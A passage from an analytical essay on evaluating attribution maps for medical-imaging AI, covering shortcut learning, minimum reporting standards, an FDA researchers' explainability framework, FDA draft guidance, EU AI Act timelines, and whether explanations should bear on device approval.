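A claim of clinical relevance needs the evidence from hospitals B and C. The group has to repeat the edits there, because a network that relies on heart size in one population may rely on something else in another. The reader study measures a benefit but doesn't show what the network uses. A network that detected pacemakers could still help clinicians at a hospital where many heart failure patients have them.

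Cautious wording can still mislead. Almost any map that highlights the heart is "consistent with clinically relevant features," but it is usually just as consistent with the network using a pacemaker. The group should name the shortcuts it hasn't ruled out. "The map highlights the heart" is more accurate than "the network focuses on the heart," which many readers will take to mean that the network relies on the heart.

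### Rewriting an overstated conclusion

Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 for devices whose explanations matter, because the stability of its maps was similar under two attribution methods. They call this "a clinically meaningful advantage invisible to accuracy-based selection". But their metrics measure only consistency, and no clinician used the maps. Their evidence supports something like this:

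> On X-rays that all three networks classified correctly, DenseNet201's maps from before and after fine-tuning overlapped by nearly the same amount under LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. We trained each network once. We did not test whether the maps marked signs of disease or helped clinicians.

To justify "clinically meaningful", they would need to show that clinicians make better decisions with DenseNet201's maps than with another network's.

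### The minimum report

To judge a claim based on agreement between maps, a reader needs to know:

- what each training regime involved, and which patients, labels, preprocessing steps and starting weights the regimes shared
- how many seeds the group used, and how well maps agreed between seeds within one regime
- every attribution method, including the network layer, the class it explained and the treatment of negative values
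- every similarity measure, with the area of any masks and the baseline scores
- how many images the group excluded and why, especially if it dropped misclassified ones
- each edit or mask, its control, and how often the edit succeeded
- the results for each outside hospital separately, and for patients without the suspected shortcut
- how many clinicians reviewed the features, what information they had and how well they agreed
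- every test that failed or gave an unclear result

Groups have the strongest incentive to leave out the failed tests. Four attribution methods and five similarity measures give 20 possible comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a group that reports only its best result still misleads readers. The simplest protection is to choose the main comparison in advance and report the others as secondary.

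Elangovan and Ting warn that a manufacturer could report only the attribution method that makes its network look stable. They cite a review in which one in three studies of explanations relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. They also want benchmarks to penalise networks whose stability scores vary between methods, and to list the score for each method. The separate scores are essential because a network whose maps changed completely under every method would show no variation between methods, and so would avoid the penalty.

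### A framework from FDA researchers

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes four criteria for the explanations that a device gives clinicians. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their framework is a research proposal, not FDA policy.

| Criterion | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar images get similar explanations | Add noise, rotate or shift the image, then compare the maps by IoU, SSIM or mean squared error |
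| Plausibility | The explanation matches what experts regard as the evidence | Measure overlap or rank correlation with expert annotations |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | The explanation reflects how the model works | Randomise the weights, delete features, or test the method on a transparent model whose reasoning is known |
| Usefulness | The explanation helps clinicians do their task | Have clinicians do the task with and without it |

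They also designed a scorecard to accompany each explanation method. It lists the method, its intended users and task, its known limitations and failures, how the developers validated it, and its results on the four criteria. "Clinical relevance" appears under usefulness and means that the explanation addresses the clinician's task. An explanation could meet that standard without showing that a feature stays associated with the disease at other hospitals.

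The researchers tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. They trained a detection network on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on lesions with a radius of 5 mm so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two attribution methods. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and measures the effect on the output, while Eigen CAM displays the main patterns in the network's feature maps.

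Changing the simulated radiation dose or rotating the image altered the maps noticeably, though the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM's. Covering the region Ablation CAM highlighted lowered the network's accuracy, but covering Eigen CAM's region did not, so Lago and colleagues judged Ablation CAM more faithful.

The drop in accuracy is good evidence for that judgment, but an image they present as an example of high fidelity is less convincing. Covering its brightest region changed the map a lot but left the prediction the same. If the network had depended on that region, the prediction would probably have changed too.

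Consistency in this framework measures how stable the maps are when the image changes and the network stays fixed. A device could pass this test and still produce different maps after its manufacturer retrained the network. A good consistency score is therefore not evidence that maps agree across training regimes, and a group comparing regimes should report stability to image changes and stability across regimes separately.

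The order of the tests can also hide shortcuts a model has learned. Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and asking clinicians to judge only the explanations that pass all three. This saves clinicians' time when a manufacturer is choosing a display. But the researchers also describe a map that would highlight patient information in the background because a flawed classifier used it. Such a map would have low plausibility and high fidelity, so their procedure could discard it, although an auditor needs to see it. An audit should test fidelity before plausibility and keep the implausible maps.

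The researchers did not test usefulness in their example or set a passing threshold for any criterion. They leave manufacturers to justify one for each application, so a completed scorecard doesn't by itself show that an explanation is good enough.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for review and how they should manage a device throughout its life. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the agency had made finalising it a priority for the coming year. Even the final version will mostly be advice, because "should" in FDA guidance means the agency recommends something but doesn't require it.

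The FDA's draft treats attribution maps as optional, mentioning heatmaps as an example of a display that users might be able to switch on or off. The FDA says explanation tools can make a model more transparent, but poorly designed ones "could also significantly mislead users", so manufacturers who include them should validate them. Explainability seems to be optional in practice too, since a 2024 survey cited by Elangovan and Ting found that it varied notably among devices the agency had already cleared.

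The validation recommendations focus on performance. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should report results by patient group, site and equipment. The agency also warns about shortcuts, especially when different patient groups come from different sites. For software that helps clinicians interpret images, reader studies usually provide the main evidence.

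Several of the draft's recommendations would also help someone judge agreement between training regimes. Manufacturers should describe how they trained the model, including any federated learning, and identify the data used to produce any pretrained weights. They should fix the analysis plan before the study and explain any differences between the tested and released versions. The draft's recommendations on repeatability and reproducibility concern repeated measurements of the same patient, not retraining.

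The FDA notes that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not control it adequately. By that reasoning, a manufacturer whose network misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain might have to fix the network rather than just add a warning to the label.

The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

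### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, but these don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the requirements will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

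As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee a system must also be able to interpret its output correctly with the tools available. These provisions do not require attribution maps, so a manufacturer could try to satisfy them with, for example, clear instructions and well-calibrated probabilities. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change that the manufacturer planned in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. The FDA's change control plans follow a similar principle.

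These rules may change again before 2028. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate European Commission proposal to remove AI medical devices from the high-risk rules unless the Commission later brings them back. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, was still campaigning against such an exemption in September 2026 (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

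### Should approval fix the attribution method?

Elangovan and Ting propose that manufacturers who claim their device is explainable should name the attribution method in the submission and validate the explanations again if they change the method. They also want monitoring after approval to check that hospitals use the approved method. Otherwise, regulators might approve a device with Grad-CAM and clinicians might later see LayerCAM maps that nobody had validated.

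This proposal is sensible for maps that clinicians see. A new attribution method changes the map but not the model's diagnosis, so a manufacturer that monitored only diagnostic accuracy would miss any effect. The case is weaker for maps that developers use only to look for faults, and developers should be free to try as many methods as they like.

But the map can change even if the method stays the same. Grad-CAM can produce a different map if the manufacturer applies it to another layer or changes the threshold for the coloured overlay. Retraining the network can also change the map, so by the researchers' reasoning it should lead to revalidation too.

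A strict rule could also delay improvements. If a manufacturer discovers that its method fails a randomisation test, regulators should want the manufacturer to switch quickly. A change control plan could reconcile the two aims by specifying in advance which tests of faithfulness and usefulness a replacement must pass. Elangovan and Ting also see these plans as a natural place to specify the method.

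### Should explanations count towards approval?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes the best-known case against requiring explanations. It argues that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows a location, but clinicians have to guess what the model found there and may assume it was the sign they would have looked for. The paper favors thorough internal and external validation instead, and cautions against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Explanations can still help developers and auditors find faults.

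Studies of clinicians give this view some support. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm from a biased model. Lago and colleagues cite another study in which readers did worse after seeing deliberately incorrect computer-generated marks. Medicine also accepts some drugs with poorly understood mechanisms because trials have shown that the drugs work.

Elangovan and Ting reply that unstable explanations undermine clinicians' trust even when the diagnoses are correct. This is probably true, but trust is useful only if the model is trustworthy, and a stable map could make clinicians more willing to follow a biased model. They also write that FDA guidance "requires explainability proportional to clinical risk", but FDA guidance is not binding, and the document they cite is the one on planning updates. They list *The false hope* among the papers that treat trustworthy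 explanations as a prerequisite for clinical adoption, although it argues nearly the opposite.

Evidence of performance covers only the patients in the study. A network that relies on detecting chest drains, for example, can do well in a study where most patients have already been treated. Regulators who know what a network relies on can ask for results from the patients in whom it is likely to fail. But editing tests show this reliance more directly than attribution maps do.

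Approval should therefore depend mainly on performance, including in the patient groups where a shortcut would fail. Attribution maps can help suggest which groups those are. A device may deserve approval even if nobody knows which features it uses, but researchers who write that a network has learned clinically relevant features need evidence about the features themselves, because accuracy alone cannot support that claim.
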